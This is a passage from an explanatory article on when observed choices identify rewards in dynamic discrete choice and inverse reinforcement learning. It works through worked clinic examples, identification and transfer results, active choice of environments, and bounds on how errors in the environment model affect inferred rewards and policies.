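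Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", and the clinic example shows why. If we set the reward for waiting to zero, along with the reward for going home, the choices imply a reward of 2 for treating. This is the folded reward for each action, minus 4, so the standard normalisation produces the reward that fails when the drug changes.

A wrong normalisation still gives correct predictions for some changes to the reward, but not for others. If the hospital charges the clinician a fee of 1 per treatment, the gap between treating and waiting falls from 2 to 1 under all four rewards in the table, and the predicted treatment rate is 73% under each. If the reward for treating doubles instead, the burden under the original reward rises from 1 to 2 and the rate falls to 73%, but under the normalised reward, the value of treating goes from 2 to 4 and the rate rises to 98%.

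Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions survive whatever normalisation the analyst picks.

| Change | Does the predicted behaviour survive? |
|---|---|
| Add preset amounts to rewards | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action, leaving the states and dynamics alone | Yes |
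| Change one action's rewards by a percentage | No |
| Give one group another group's rewards | Only in special cases, such as replacing all the rewards when both groups face the same dynamics |
| Add a new action | Only if its rewards and dynamics are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Change the dynamics | Only under restrictive conditions |

"Preset" means that the analyst can state the amount before estimating the reward. Without this requirement, almost any change could count as an addition, because the analyst could calculate the amount from arbitrary numbers set by the normalisation.

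Analysts can check the harder cases from data on how states change. Let P(a) be the table of transition probabilities under action a, let J be the action whose rewards the analyst fixes, and let I be the identity matrix. Writing r(a) for the list of rewards for action a in every state, all the rewards that fit the choices satisfy

r(a) = A(a) r(J) + b(a), where A(a) = (I − βP(a))(I − βP(J))⁻¹.

The list b(a) depends only on the choice probabilities, the discount factor and the dynamics, so the only free numbers are those in r(J). When only the dynamics change, the prediction is the same under every normalisation if and only if A(a) stays the same for every action. Few realistic changes meet this condition.

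Predicting welfare, meaning how much better or worse off people would be, requires stronger conditions than predicting behaviour. Adding preset amounts to rewards meets these conditions, but multiplying every reward by the same number does not, even though the resulting behaviour is predictable.

### Bus engines, new firms and farmland

Rust used his inferred reward to predict how often Zurcher would replace engines if replacement cost more or less. He changed only the replacement cost, keeping the running costs, the discount factor and the way buses gain mileage the same. Behaviour alone did not determine every number in the reward, so Rust fixed the rest by assuming that a replacement costs the same at every mileage and that the running cost is zero at zero mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that the first assumption could fail, for example if the old engine's resale value depends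 on its mileage.

Whether Rust's prediction holds depends on how the cost rises. Two versions of Zurcher's reward could lead to the same replacements, if we ignore a month's discounting. In the first, a replacement costs 10 units. In the second, it costs 8 units at once and 2 more the following month, while the new engine is being run in. The two versions still lead to the same replacements if every replacement costs 1 unit more. But they may lead to different ones if the immediate cost rises by 10%, because that adds 1 unit in the first version and only 0.8 in the second.

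Kalouptsidi and colleagues treat Rust's prediction as a percentage change, which would suit a rise in mechanics' wages, and show that behaviour does not determine it. Stating the rise in dollars doesn't avoid the problem, because the exchange rate between dollars and units of reward depends on the estimated replacement cost. If an engine costs $8,000, a unit of reward is worth $800 when the estimated cost is 10 units and $1,000 when it is 8.

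A normalisation can do more damage when a government plans to subsidise new firms. A firm's decision to enter a market depends on its entry cost, its fixed cost of operating and the scrap value it recovers on leaving. Researchers can't estimate all three separately from firms' choices alone, so they often set one to zero. If they set the fixed cost to zero, staying in business looks very profitable, and the estimated entry cost and scrap value must both be high to explain why firms don't all enter and stay. A percentage subsidy on that inflated entry cost then seems to make repeated entry and exit worthwhile, so the predicted effects on turnover and welfare are too large. If researchers instead set the scrap value to zero, the estimated entry cost may be negative. In that case, a percentage subsidy moves the cost closer to zero and so appears to discourage entry.

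Kalouptsidi and colleagues also tested a normalisation against outside evidence. In a 2013 study of American landowners' decisions about whether to plant crops, Scott had set some of the costs of switching land use to zero. The later team added the resale prices of farmland. The price of a field is a rough measure of V, the total future reward from owning it, which choices alone do not determine. With the prices included, the team rejected Scott's assumption that those costs were zero.

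The two sets of estimates still predicted the same long-run response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted opposite responses to a higher cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause. Using land prices this way requires further assumptions about how the land market works, but it tests the normalisation, which no amount of choice data can do.

### The Danish car tax

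Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for researchers to learn much from past changes. According to Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore inferred Danes' preferences from how they owned and traded cars under the existing tax, and then simulated other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

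The simulated reform changes the price of a new car and the cost of driving, but not people's tastes. If those were the only changes, and their sizes in units of reward were known, the predicted behaviour would be the same under any normalisation. But the size of a tax in units of reward depends on how much weight people give to money, which the researchers have to estimate. Car markets in the simulation also reach a new equilibrium, so prices can change by amounts that depend on the estimated preferences. The results therefore depend on the form the researchers chose for the reward.

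That reliance can be reasonable. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider rewards made up of fixed costs and a part that depends on measured quantities such as profits. If the formula is right and the measured quantities vary enough, choices determine the weights on the measured part, though not the fixed costs. This is enough to predict the effects of changes to the measured part or to how market conditions evolve. The choices alone would not determine these predictions, so an error in the formula can affect them even if the model fits the past well.

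### Weaker assumptions and ranges of predictions

Economists have begun to replace arbitrary zeros with assumptions that are easier to defend. In *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, Budanova and Mbakop (2026) describe a method that restricts only the signs and general shapes of costs, then calculates the lowest and highest predictions consistent with the observed choices. Their own contribution is a way to put confidence intervals around these limits. A planner can act on the resulting range if every prediction in it favours the same decision.

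Similar restrictions can help narrow down the discount factor, which choices alone also leave undetermined. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) note that most studies assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. They looked at crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, assuming that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability was enough to put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848. These farmers therefore seem to care less about the future than most studies assume.

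The Gumbel distribution behind the soft-optimal rule is another assumption that the data often can't test. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, warn that predictions can be particularly sensitive to it, because it affects both the inferred reward and the behaviour predicted from that reward. Their method finds the smallest and largest predictions as the distribution moves away from the assumed one.

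### Observing the expert in a second environment

A different remedy is to collect another kind of data. Suppose that the analyst also watches the clinician use the weaker drug, and sees a treatment rate of 50%. Call the value of a recovery R and the burden c. The original drug raises the chance of recovery by 0.3 and the weaker one by 0.1, so

0.3R − c = 2, and 0.1R − c = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.2R = 2, so a recovery is worth 10 and the burden is 1. The 10 was a convention when the analyst had seen only one drug, but now the clinician's choices determine it.

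Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards on states and actions. If soft-optimal policies in two sufficiently different environments share the same reward, together they determine that reward up to a constant added everywhere, which never affects decisions. Each environment has its own unknown values V, but every state-action pair gives one equation, so there are usually enough equations to find both sets of values. A difference in discount factors can also make the environments different enough.

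Not every change of environment helps. If all patients at a second hospital are 0.1 more likely to recover, whether treated or not, treatment still raises the chance of recovery by 0.3, and the second equation repeats the first. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in general, the reward remains ambiguous if some shaping in one environment, once written as a function of state and action, has the same effect as some shaping in the other.

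Environments that differ only slightly are nearly as unhelpful in practice. With 100 patients on each drug, the 95% interval for the value of a recovery would be roughly 10 ± 4. If the second drug had instead raised the chance of recovery by 0.28, close to the original 0.3, the interval would be 10 ± 41. The theorem would still apply, but the interval would include negative values, so the analyst could not be sure that the clinician wanted patients to recover.

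The calculation also assumes that the burden is the same for both drugs. A weaker drug may have milder side effects, in which case the reward changes along with the dynamics. If the burden can also depend on whether treatment works, two drugs are not enough to determine the reward. For example, a recovery worth 5, with a bonus of 2 for successful treatment and a penalty of 3 for failure, fits both treatment rates exactly.

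A deadline can sometimes take the place of a second environment. Cao and colleagues show that if the reward stays the same over time and the analyst knows the reward at the end, changes in the expert's policy as the deadline approaches can determine the rest of the reward function. This works because future rewards influence the expert's choices less when less time remains. It also requires that the expert's actions can produce sufficiently varied paths through the states.

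For many purposes the analyst only needs a reward that works in the new environment, which is a weaker requirement than finding the true one. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) builds on the condition from Cao and colleagues. According to Rawat and Rust, the paper also gives a condition on the transition probabilities that guarantees the reward will transfer even when it is not fully determined.

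Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied the same question in *Towards the transferability of rewards recovered via regularized inverse reinforcement learning* (2024). Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations in one environment determine only some aspects of the reward, and that the inferred reward transfers if those aspects sufficiently cover what matters in the new environment. Researchers can measure this overlap as an angle between the sets of reward changes that leave behaviour unaffected in each environment.

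### Choosing which environments to observe

In November 2026, Villin and colleagues proposed a method for choosing the environments. It suits cases where the environment is easy to change but the expert's time is scarce. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method starts with a fixed list of available environments.

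1. Ask the expert for demonstrations in each environment in turn, and keep cycling through the list until the estimate of the reward is fairly reliable.
2. For each environment, use that estimate to calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to different changes in the reward. A change that would not affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, cannot be detected there.
3. Choose the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.
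4. Collect new demonstrations there, update the estimate and return to step 2.

Villin and colleagues judge the result by its worst-case loss. For each environment on the list, they find the best policy under the inferred reward and measure how much of the expert's true reward it loses, then take the largest loss. They prove that after n rounds this loss is at most proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The error in the reward shrinks more slowly, at about 1/√n, because the loss depends on the square of that error.

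A longer list of environments lengthens the initial cycling but does not change the 1/n rate. In environments that are not on the list, part of the loss may never disappear, because it can depend on aspects of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

The team tested the method on small random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. Each list had ten environments, and each method received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the worst-case loss, multiplied by 100, in 1,000 environments that were not on the list.

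| Method | List of evenly different environments | List of unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most when some environments were much more informative than others. When the environments were all about equally different, it cycled through them anyway. The bottom two rows show a risk of inferring a reward to prepare for new conditions. With demonstrations from a single environment, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than copying the expert.

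Active choice reduced the number of demonstrations most in a set of 100 random mazes, where it needed 20 to reach the worst-case loss that cycling reached with 100. But this result is for the version that skips the initial cycling, and the 1/n guarantee does not cover that version. The full method used a third of its demonstrations for cycling and caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues suspect that less cycling than their theory requires would be enough.

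Active choice often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the ordinary squares all have the same reward. A person choosing demonstrations by hand would probably have discarded those mazes.

The experts in these tests were simulated and followed the soft-optimal rule exactly. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how random the expert's choices are. If the expert departs from the assumed rule, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the reward the expert loses by doing so. The listed environments must also be available, which rules out most uses in medicine and tax policy, where analysts can only use changes that have already happened. The analyst must know the exact dynamics of every environment on the list, because estimating the reward and choosing the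 next environment both require solving the expert's decision problem in those environments.

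## What does a small error in the environment model do to the reward and to the decisions?

In hospitals, on roads and in car markets, analysts have only an approximate model of the environment's dynamics. A small error in that model can make the inferred reward badly wrong yet leave some decisions based on that reward unaffected.

### A wrong treatment effect

In the clinic example, the clinician treats 88% of patients, which implies that treating is worth 2 more than waiting. If we use the true benefit of 0.3, which the clinician knows, and value a recovery at 10, we infer that the burden of treatment is 1.

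Now suppose that the analyst's model has the benefit wrong, perhaps because the records leave out how sick the patients looked. The choices still imply a gap of 2, so the analyst solves

10 × (modelled benefit) − c = 2.

A modelled benefit of 0.2 gives an inferred burden of 0, and a modelled benefit of 0.4 gives an inferred burden of 2. An error of ten percentage points in the effect of treatment therefore either removes the inferred burden or doubles it, and both models still fit the clinician's choices perfectly.

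The harm depends on which environment model the planner then combines with the reward. The table shows the predicted treatment rates.

| Model used for planning | Burden 0 (inferred with a benefit of 0.2) | Burden 1 (inferred with 0.3) | Burden 2 (inferred with 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original drug, same benefit as in the inference | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Original drug, correct benefit of 0.3 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
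| New drug, correct benefit of 0.15 | 82% | 62% | 38% |
| New drug, benefit wrong by the same amount as before | 62% | 62% | 62% |

If the planner uses the same model that the analyst used to infer the reward, the errors in the model and the reward cancel. An analyst who undervalues the treatment by one unit also underestimates its burden by one unit, and only the difference affects the prediction. Google's routes through Nottingham improved for the same reason.

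Correcting the model can then make the predictions worse. If the hospital runs a careful trial, finds that the benefit is really 0.3 and keeps the old reward, its predicted treatment rate moves from the correct figure to 95% or 73%. The hospital has to infer the reward again with the corrected model.

The new drug is a harder case because the hospital has measured its benefit of 0.15 correctly. The right prediction is 62%, but the two wrong rewards give 82% and 38% because the burden in each still includes an error from the old drug's model.

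The predicted gap in value for the new drug is 2 + 10 × (modelled benefit of the new drug − modelled benefit of the original drug), so the prediction is right whenever the model has the difference between the drugs right. An analyst who estimates both drugs from the same flawed records may predict better than one who has a proper trial of the new drug and flawed records of the old one, because the errors in the two estimates can cancel. They cancel fully only if they are equal. If the flaw instead shrinks both benefits to two-thirds of their true size, giving 0.2 for the original drug and 0.1 for the new one, the errors are unequal and the predicted rate is 73%.

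Recommending a treatment tolerates more error than predicting how often the clinician will choose it, because an error changes the recommendation only if it changes which option looks best. With the new drug, treating is better than waiting by 0.5. A planner that uses a burden of 0 calculates an advantage of 1.5, so it still recommends treatment and loses nothing. A planner that uses a burden of 2 makes an error of the same size, but it calculates that waiting is better by 0.5, and its recommendation loses 0.5 per patient, or a twentieth of the value of a recovery.

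### Why longer horizons magnify the error

The error in the burden was the error in the model, 0.1, multiplied by the value at stake, 10. The same rule holds over many steps, except that the value of a state then includes all the rewards that follow it. If the analyst keeps the same values V but replaces the true dynamics p with a model p̂, the inferred reward changes by

β Σ (p(s′ | s, a) − p̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′), summing over the possible next states s′.

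*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns this into a guarantee for settings with several decision-makers, extending an earlier result for a single decision-maker. For any reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, some reward that explains the estimated behaviour under the estimated model differs from it by at most β Σ |V(s′)(p − p̂)| for each action. A further error can arise if the analyst believes the expert sometimes takes an action that the expert never takes.

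If the environment model is only slightly wrong, some reward that fits it is always close to the true reward. But many other rewards fit the model equally well, so this does not ensure that the analyst picks the close one.

The values in the formula can also be large. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, a state can be worth up to 1/(1 − β), which is 20 at a discount factor β of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. Suppose a model with β = 0.99 mistakenly moves one percentage point of an action's transition probability from a state worth 100 to a state worth 0, an error few analysts could detect from ordinary records. The inferred reward for that action changes by 0.99, nearly the whole range of a single step's reward.

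*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the particular reward that the analyst selects with a normalisation. This error comes partly from the estimated long-run values and partly from the estimated choice probabilities. The part from the choice probabilities can grow by a factor of 1/(1 − β), and by more if the records rarely cover the situations that the normalisation refers to. An error in the environment model would affect the reward through the long-run values. The bound could help an analyst decide which estimate to improve, but it applies only to the dynamics in which the expert acted.

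### A scale for errors in rewards

To make general statements about small and large errors in a reward, we need a way to measure them. Subtracting one reward from another does not work, because doubling a reward changes its values but no decisions. Conversely, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for treating are almost equal as numbers but rank the two options in opposite orders.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore uses the STARC distance, which Skalse and other colleagues introduced a year earlier. This distance compares how two rewards rank all possible policies in a chosen environment, and it takes three steps to calculate.

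1. For each reward, consider all the versions that differ from it only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Keep the smallest version, as measured by the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
2. Divide that version by its size, so that its new size is 1. If its size is zero, leave it alone.
3. Take the straight-line distance between the two results and halve it.

The distance between two rewards always lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and at 1 they rank them in reverse order. A reward that gives every policy the same value is 0.5 away from any reward that does not. Skalse and Abate also describe 0.5 as the distance between two nearly unrelated rewards. But by their formula, rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is still a large error.

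A simplified calculation for the clinic shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose that half the patients are candidates for the original drug and half for the new one. The clinician's preferences then reduce to two gaps in value, one for each drug. With the true burden of 1, the gaps are 2 and 0.5. They become 3 and 1.5 with a burden of 0, and 1 and −0.5 with a burden of 2. If we divide each pair by its length and halve the distances between the results, the reward with no burden is about 0.11 from the true one, and the reward with the doubled burden is about 0.35 from it.

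The STARC distance also bounds the loss from using the wrong reward to choose between two policies. As a share of the range between the best and worst policies, this loss is at most some constant times the distance. For at least one pair of policies, it is also at least some smaller constant times the distance. Skalse and Abate argue that this makes STARC the right scale, because any other measure with both properties must agree with it up to constant factors. EPIC, a popular alternative, lacks these properties and can put two rewards almost a full unit apart even when no behaviour could distinguish them.

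These properties have two limitations. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.5 does not correspond to any fixed loss. Also, a planner may never choose between the two policies that give the large loss. For example, the reward with no burden is 0.11 from the true reward, yet it recommends the right option for both drugs.

### No guarantee, however small the error

Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those in which the expert acted, no inference based on a standard model of behaviour can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward. The result covers any model of behaviour that is unaffected by redistributing reward over next states, including strict maximisation and the two most common kinds of noisy choice. It holds whichever environment the analyst uses to measure the distance.

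The clinic example can illustrate the idea of the proof. Patients who receive the original drug recover with probability 0.7, but the probability in the analyst's model is 0.6. We can define a strange reward, X, that is −3 when a treated patient recovers and 7 when a treated patient does not.

1. Under the true dynamics, X averages 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 7 = 0. A clinician with this reward has no reason to prefer treating or waiting.
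2. Under the analyst's model, X averages 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 7 = 1, which favours treatment. The opposite reward, −X, averages −1 and favours waiting. In that environment the two rewards are a full unit apart.
3. A clinician with reward X and a clinician with reward −X behave identically, since each is indifferent. The analyst sees the same records for both and must infer the same reward.
4. No reward can be less than 0.5 away from both X and −X when those two are 1 apart. For at least one of the clinicians, the error is 0.5 or more.

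This version measures the distance in the analyst's model. If the analyst measures it under the true dynamics instead, the problem comes from fitting the reward to the records. For example, a reward that gives 4 for a successful treatment and −6 for a failed one averages 0 under the model but 1 in reality. The analyst could add any multiple of this reward, positive or negative, without changing the fit.

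Skalse and Abate also give an example with movement on a grid whose edges wrap around. On the ordinary grid, the agent always goes where it intends. On a slippery version, it moves straight ahead or along either forward diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward is 1 for any movement to the right, whether straight or diagonal, and −1 for any movement to the left. A second reward could be −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left. On the ordinary grid, the agent never moves diagonally, so it would go left to maximize the second reward.

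*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, showed that with any error in the dynamics, there is no guarantee of finding a reward with exactly the right best policies. It left open whether a small error in the dynamics guarantees a small error in the reward. The 2024 theorem shows that it does not when the set of rewards is unrestricted.

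A matching result holds for the discount factor. At β = 0.95, adding a reward of 95 now and a penalty of 100 at the next step leaves behaviour unchanged, because the two cancel exactly. If the true discount factor is 0.90, the pair is worth 95 − 90 = 5, and scaling up both amounts can make this value arbitrarily large. Economists usually assume a value for the discount factor, so this kind of error may be as common as errors in the dynamics.

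A third theorem concerns errors in the observed policy. A tiny change in behaviour can correspond to a complete reversal of the reward under any rule in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the soft-optimal rule. For example, a clinician who values treatment 0.02 more than no treatment treats 50.5% of patients, while one with the opposite preference treats 49.5%, and no realistic number of records would be enough to tell them apart.

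If an analyst sets the wrong value for the parameter that describes how random the expert's choices are, the inferred reward will have the wrong scale, but the ranking of policies will still be right.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward. As Skalse and Abate point out, a single strange pair of rewards would break such a guarantee, even if the inference works well for nearly all others. How much the theorem matters therefore depends on whether an analyst could plausibly encounter such a pair.

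Such rewards look implausible in the clinic. A clinician whose only reward was X would be indifferent and treat half the patients, but this clinician treats 88%. X would therefore have to be added to ordinary preferences, and it would have to be large to matter. To shift the gap in value by 1, X needs values of −3 and 7 when the model's error is 0.1, −30 and 70 when it is 0.01, and −300 and 700 when it is 0.001. A clinician who values a recovery at 10 is unlikely to have hidden feelings of that size about failed treatments, let alone ones that happen to average out to zero. An inference method that penalizes large rewards would not select such a reward either.

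Restricting the set of rewards can remove such cases. If the analyst considers only rewards that give 10 for a recovery and subtract a fixed burden for treatment, the error in the inferred burden is ten times the error in the model, so halving the model error halves the burden error. Skalse and Abate accept that a restriction may make the inference work, but point out that the restricted set must still contain the true reward. A clinician who enjoys success and hates futile treatment has a reward outside this set, and the analyst would infer an ordinary burden with no warning of the mistake.

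Forbidding rewards that depend on the next state would exclude X, but this restriction is not enough, because potential shaping creates a similar problem. If the clinician gets an extra k for each recovery and gives it back when the patient goes home, a recovery probability of 0.7 adds 0.7k to the reward for treating. Under a model with a recovery probability of 0.6, the clinician gives back only 0.6k on average, so treatment appears to gain 0.1k. Since k can be any number, the error again has no limit. The analyst also needs to limit the size of the rewards or build them from a few known features.

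Even a limit on the size of the raw reward is not enough for the third theorem, because adding a large shaping term to a tiny preference can bring the total to whatever size the limit requires. It would help to assume that the expert's real preferences are strong enough to show in behaviour, and analysts can check that assumption against the records.

Another option is a guarantee that holds with high probability. If the true reward is probably simple and the inference method searches for simple rewards, the guarantee only has to cover simple rewards. Skalse and Abate outline this approach but do not work out how well it performs on particular problems.

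An earlier analysis by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan assumed that one reward fits the data better than all others. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have many best-fitting rewards. Their objection is sound for a full table of rewards, but less so for a reward with two or three well-chosen features.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ordinary cases are milder than the worst case. In their longer study, Skalse and Abate cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong assumptions about human behaviour led to large errors in the reward, but better assumptions reduced them. Those experiments dealt with human irrationality, not the dynamics, so they support the point only by analogy.

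The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that an inferred reward must be accurate because the environment model is accurate, but it is not evidence that a particular reward is wrong. Analysts still have to say which rewards they consider possible, and why.

### A bound on lost performance

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more encouraging result about the policy that the inference produces. It studies a learner that receives demonstrations from an environment slightly different from its own, such as a car learning from recordings of another car with different brakes.

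The learner sees how often the expert visited each state. It then looks for a policy that visits every state equally often in its own environment, and among such policies it takes the most random one. This is a form of maximum entropy IRL, and the reward it infers is a score for each state. Viano and colleagues compare the resulting policy with the one that the same method would have produced if the expert had demonstrated in the learner's own environment. They prove that

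loss ≤ β × Rmax × d / (1 − β)².

- The loss is the difference between the two policies' total discounted rewards. Both totals use the expert's true reward and the learner's environment.
- β is the discount factor.
- Rmax is the largest reward in any state, ignoring its sign.
- d measures the mismatch in the dynamics. For each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, then take the largest sum. If treated patients recover with probability 0.7 in one environment and 0.6 in the other, d is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

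The proof uses the fact that the reward depends only on states, so two policies that visit the states equally often earn the same total. The policy learned from mismatched demonstrations therefore earns in the learner's environment what the expert earned in its own. The policy learned from demonstrations in the learner's environment earns what the expert would have earned there. The loss is the difference between the best totals available in the two environments, and a standard result limits that difference.

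With rewards between 0 and 1 and d = 0.02, which means that the model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability, the bound gives these figures:

| Discount factor | Highest possible total | Bound on the loss at d = 0.02 | Misplaced probability that keeps the bound to 10% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 1.8 | 0.56 percentage points |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7.6 | 0.26 percentage points |
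| 0.99 | 100 | 198 | 0.05 percentage points |

At a discount factor of 0.95, the policy could lose up to 7.6 out of a possible 20, so the bound still provides a weak guarantee. At 0.99, the bound is 198, which is uninformative because the largest possible loss is 100.

Subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves Rmax without changing the difference in value between any two policies, so the bounds fall to 3.8 out of 20 and 99 out of 100. The second bound is still too loose to be useful in practice.

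### How pessimistic is the bound?

To support their claim that their bound is tight, Viano and colleagues give an example in which the agent makes a single choice. One action leads to a good state, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a bad state, where it is −1. In the expert's environment, the good action leads to the bad state 1% of the time, so d is 0.02. In the learner's environment, it never does. The expert always chooses the good action but is recorded in the bad state 1% of the time. To match those records, the learner deliberately chooses the bad action 1% of the time.

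The loss in this example is β × d / (1 − β), or 0.38 at a discount factor of 0.95. Like the bound, it grows in proportion to the mismatch d, but it is a twentieth of the bound's value of 7.6. The example therefore shows that the bound scales correctly with the mismatch, but it doesn't settle whether it does so with the horizon.

A small change to the example brings the loss much closer to the bound. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it spends on a path and nothing after it leaves. On the expert's path, walking forward carries a 1% risk of slipping off at each step. The learner's path is dry, so it has no such risk. To match the expert's record, the learner deliberately steps off the path 1% of the time at every step. At β = 0.95, it earns 16.8 out of a possible 20, a loss of 3.2 compared with the improved bound of 3.8. At β = 0.99, it earns about 50 out of 100. An error of one percentage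 point halves its performance because the error applies at every step.

In both examples, the learner copies the expert's accidents as if they were deliberate. The inferred reward is still higher on the path than on the ground beside it. A planner that took the best action under that reward, instead of matching how often the expert visited each state, would stay on the path and lose nothing. Much of the loss therefore comes from how the learner uses the reward.

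Viano and colleagues experimented on small grids, adding random movement to the expert's environment, the learner's or both. The standard method performed worse as the mismatch grew, which their theory predicts. The robust algorithm they propose generally did better than the standard method when the mismatch was large.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. Viano and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the merit of an action depends on the dynamics, so a learner in a different environment should not copy a preference for the action itself. That makes sense for steering a car, but it excludes the clinician's case, where the burden comes from the act of treating.

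Recording each treatment as part of the patient's next state would not solve the problem. The learner would then have to match both the number of patients treated and the number of treated patients who recovered, and no policy can do both if the drug works less well in the learner's environment. Viano and colleagues give a condition for checking whether any policy can match the expert's visits, and their theorem applies only when one can.

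The main theorem's bound also depends on the expert being a strict maximiser. For a soft-optimal expert, the bound has an extra term that grows with the square root of d and with 1/(1 − β)³. With two actions, d = 0.02 and β = 0.95, this term is nearly 2,900, although the largest possible loss is 20. The soft-optimal rule may not be that much more fragile in practice, but the proof gives no useful guarantee for it, and most methods in use assume it. The bound for planning in a new environment with an inferred reward has a similar term.

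Viano and colleagues suggest using the theorem to decide how accurate a simulator must be when an analyst builds one of the expert's environment and matches the expert inside it. This can mislead because the theorem then limits the loss only inside the simulator, and the policy's total reward can change by as much again when it moves to the real system.

Suppose the real path is slippery but the simulated one is dry. In the simulator, the learner reproduces the expert's record by stepping off 1% of the time. On the real path, it still steps off 1% of the time and also slips 1% of the time, so it leaves about twice as often as the expert did. At β = 0.99, the expert earns 50 and the learner earns 34. Testing the learner in the simulator would not have revealed the problem, because it looked exactly as good as the expert there.

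### Aims and performance

Skalse and Abate find that a tiny error in the environment model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, while Viano and colleagues find that the loss in a policy's performance is at most proportional to the model error. Both are right because they measure different harms. Skalse and Abate check whether the inferred reward, as a description of the expert's aims, ranks every policy correctly. Viano and colleagues measure how much one policy earns in one environment. The clinic example shows both results, since the wrong model doubled the inferred burden but did not change the policy for the original drug.

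The first result is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to know what clinicians care about. Suppose an auditor compares two hospitals with identical priorities and treatment rates, but the analyst's model overstates the benefit of treatment at one of them by 0.1. The auditor would conclude that clinicians there find treatment twice as burdensome as clinicians at the other hospital do. Testing the policies would not reveal the mistake, because both would match their clinicians perfectly.

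A company that only wants good routes on the same roads can tolerate a reward that contains many corrections for errors in its map, as long as it uses the reward with that same map. Even then, the bound is informative only if the horizon is short or the map is very accurate.

Reusing a reward in new conditions falls between these two cases. In their longer study, Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee can cover every possible new environment, even when the original model is exactly right. The most useful recent progress comes from pursuing a narrower goal. For example, Villin and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

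The clinic example suggests how the same restriction could help an analyst whose model is wrong. For the new drug, a burden that is wrong by 1 reduces the total by about 0.1 units per patient if the planner follows the soft-optimal rule and the total includes the value of the random terms. A burden that is wrong by 0.1 reduces it by about 0.001. Reducing the error in the original drug's modelled benefit from ten percentage points to one would therefore cut the loss about a hundredfold. Recording more of the clinician's decisions would not have this effect, because the analyst would still infer the same wrong burden from them.

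## What if the expert's own picture of the environment was wrong?

People choose actions based on what they believe will happen. A commuter who thinks a bridge still charges a toll may drive twenty minutes out of the way to avoid it, although the city abolished the toll last year. An analyst who knows the bridge is free and faster sees the commuter avoid it and infers that the commuter dislikes the bridge. A route planner using the inferred reward would always send the commuter another way, even though the commuter only wanted to save money.

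The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose the analyst correctly puts the drug's benefit at 0.3, but the clinician thinks it is 0.2. The clinician feels no burden in treating, so treatment seems better than waiting by 10 × 0.2 = 2, and 88% of patients get it. The analyst uses the true benefit and infers a burden of 1, as in the original example.

As with an error in the analyst's model, the harm comes when someone uses the inferred reward for another drug. If the new drug's true benefit is 0.05, a clinician who knows the benefit and feels no burden would prefer treating by 0.5, but a planner using the inferred burden of 1 would prefer waiting by 0.5.

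The analyst therefore needs the expert's beliefs about the dynamics to infer the reward, and the true dynamics to plan. Researchers call these beliefs the subjective or internal dynamics. In this example, an analyst who shared the clinician's mistake would have inferred the right burden.

### Estimating beliefs and rewards together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out to estimate the reward, the expert's beliefs and the true dynamics from the same demonstrations. Their method maximises the sum, over all recorded steps, of

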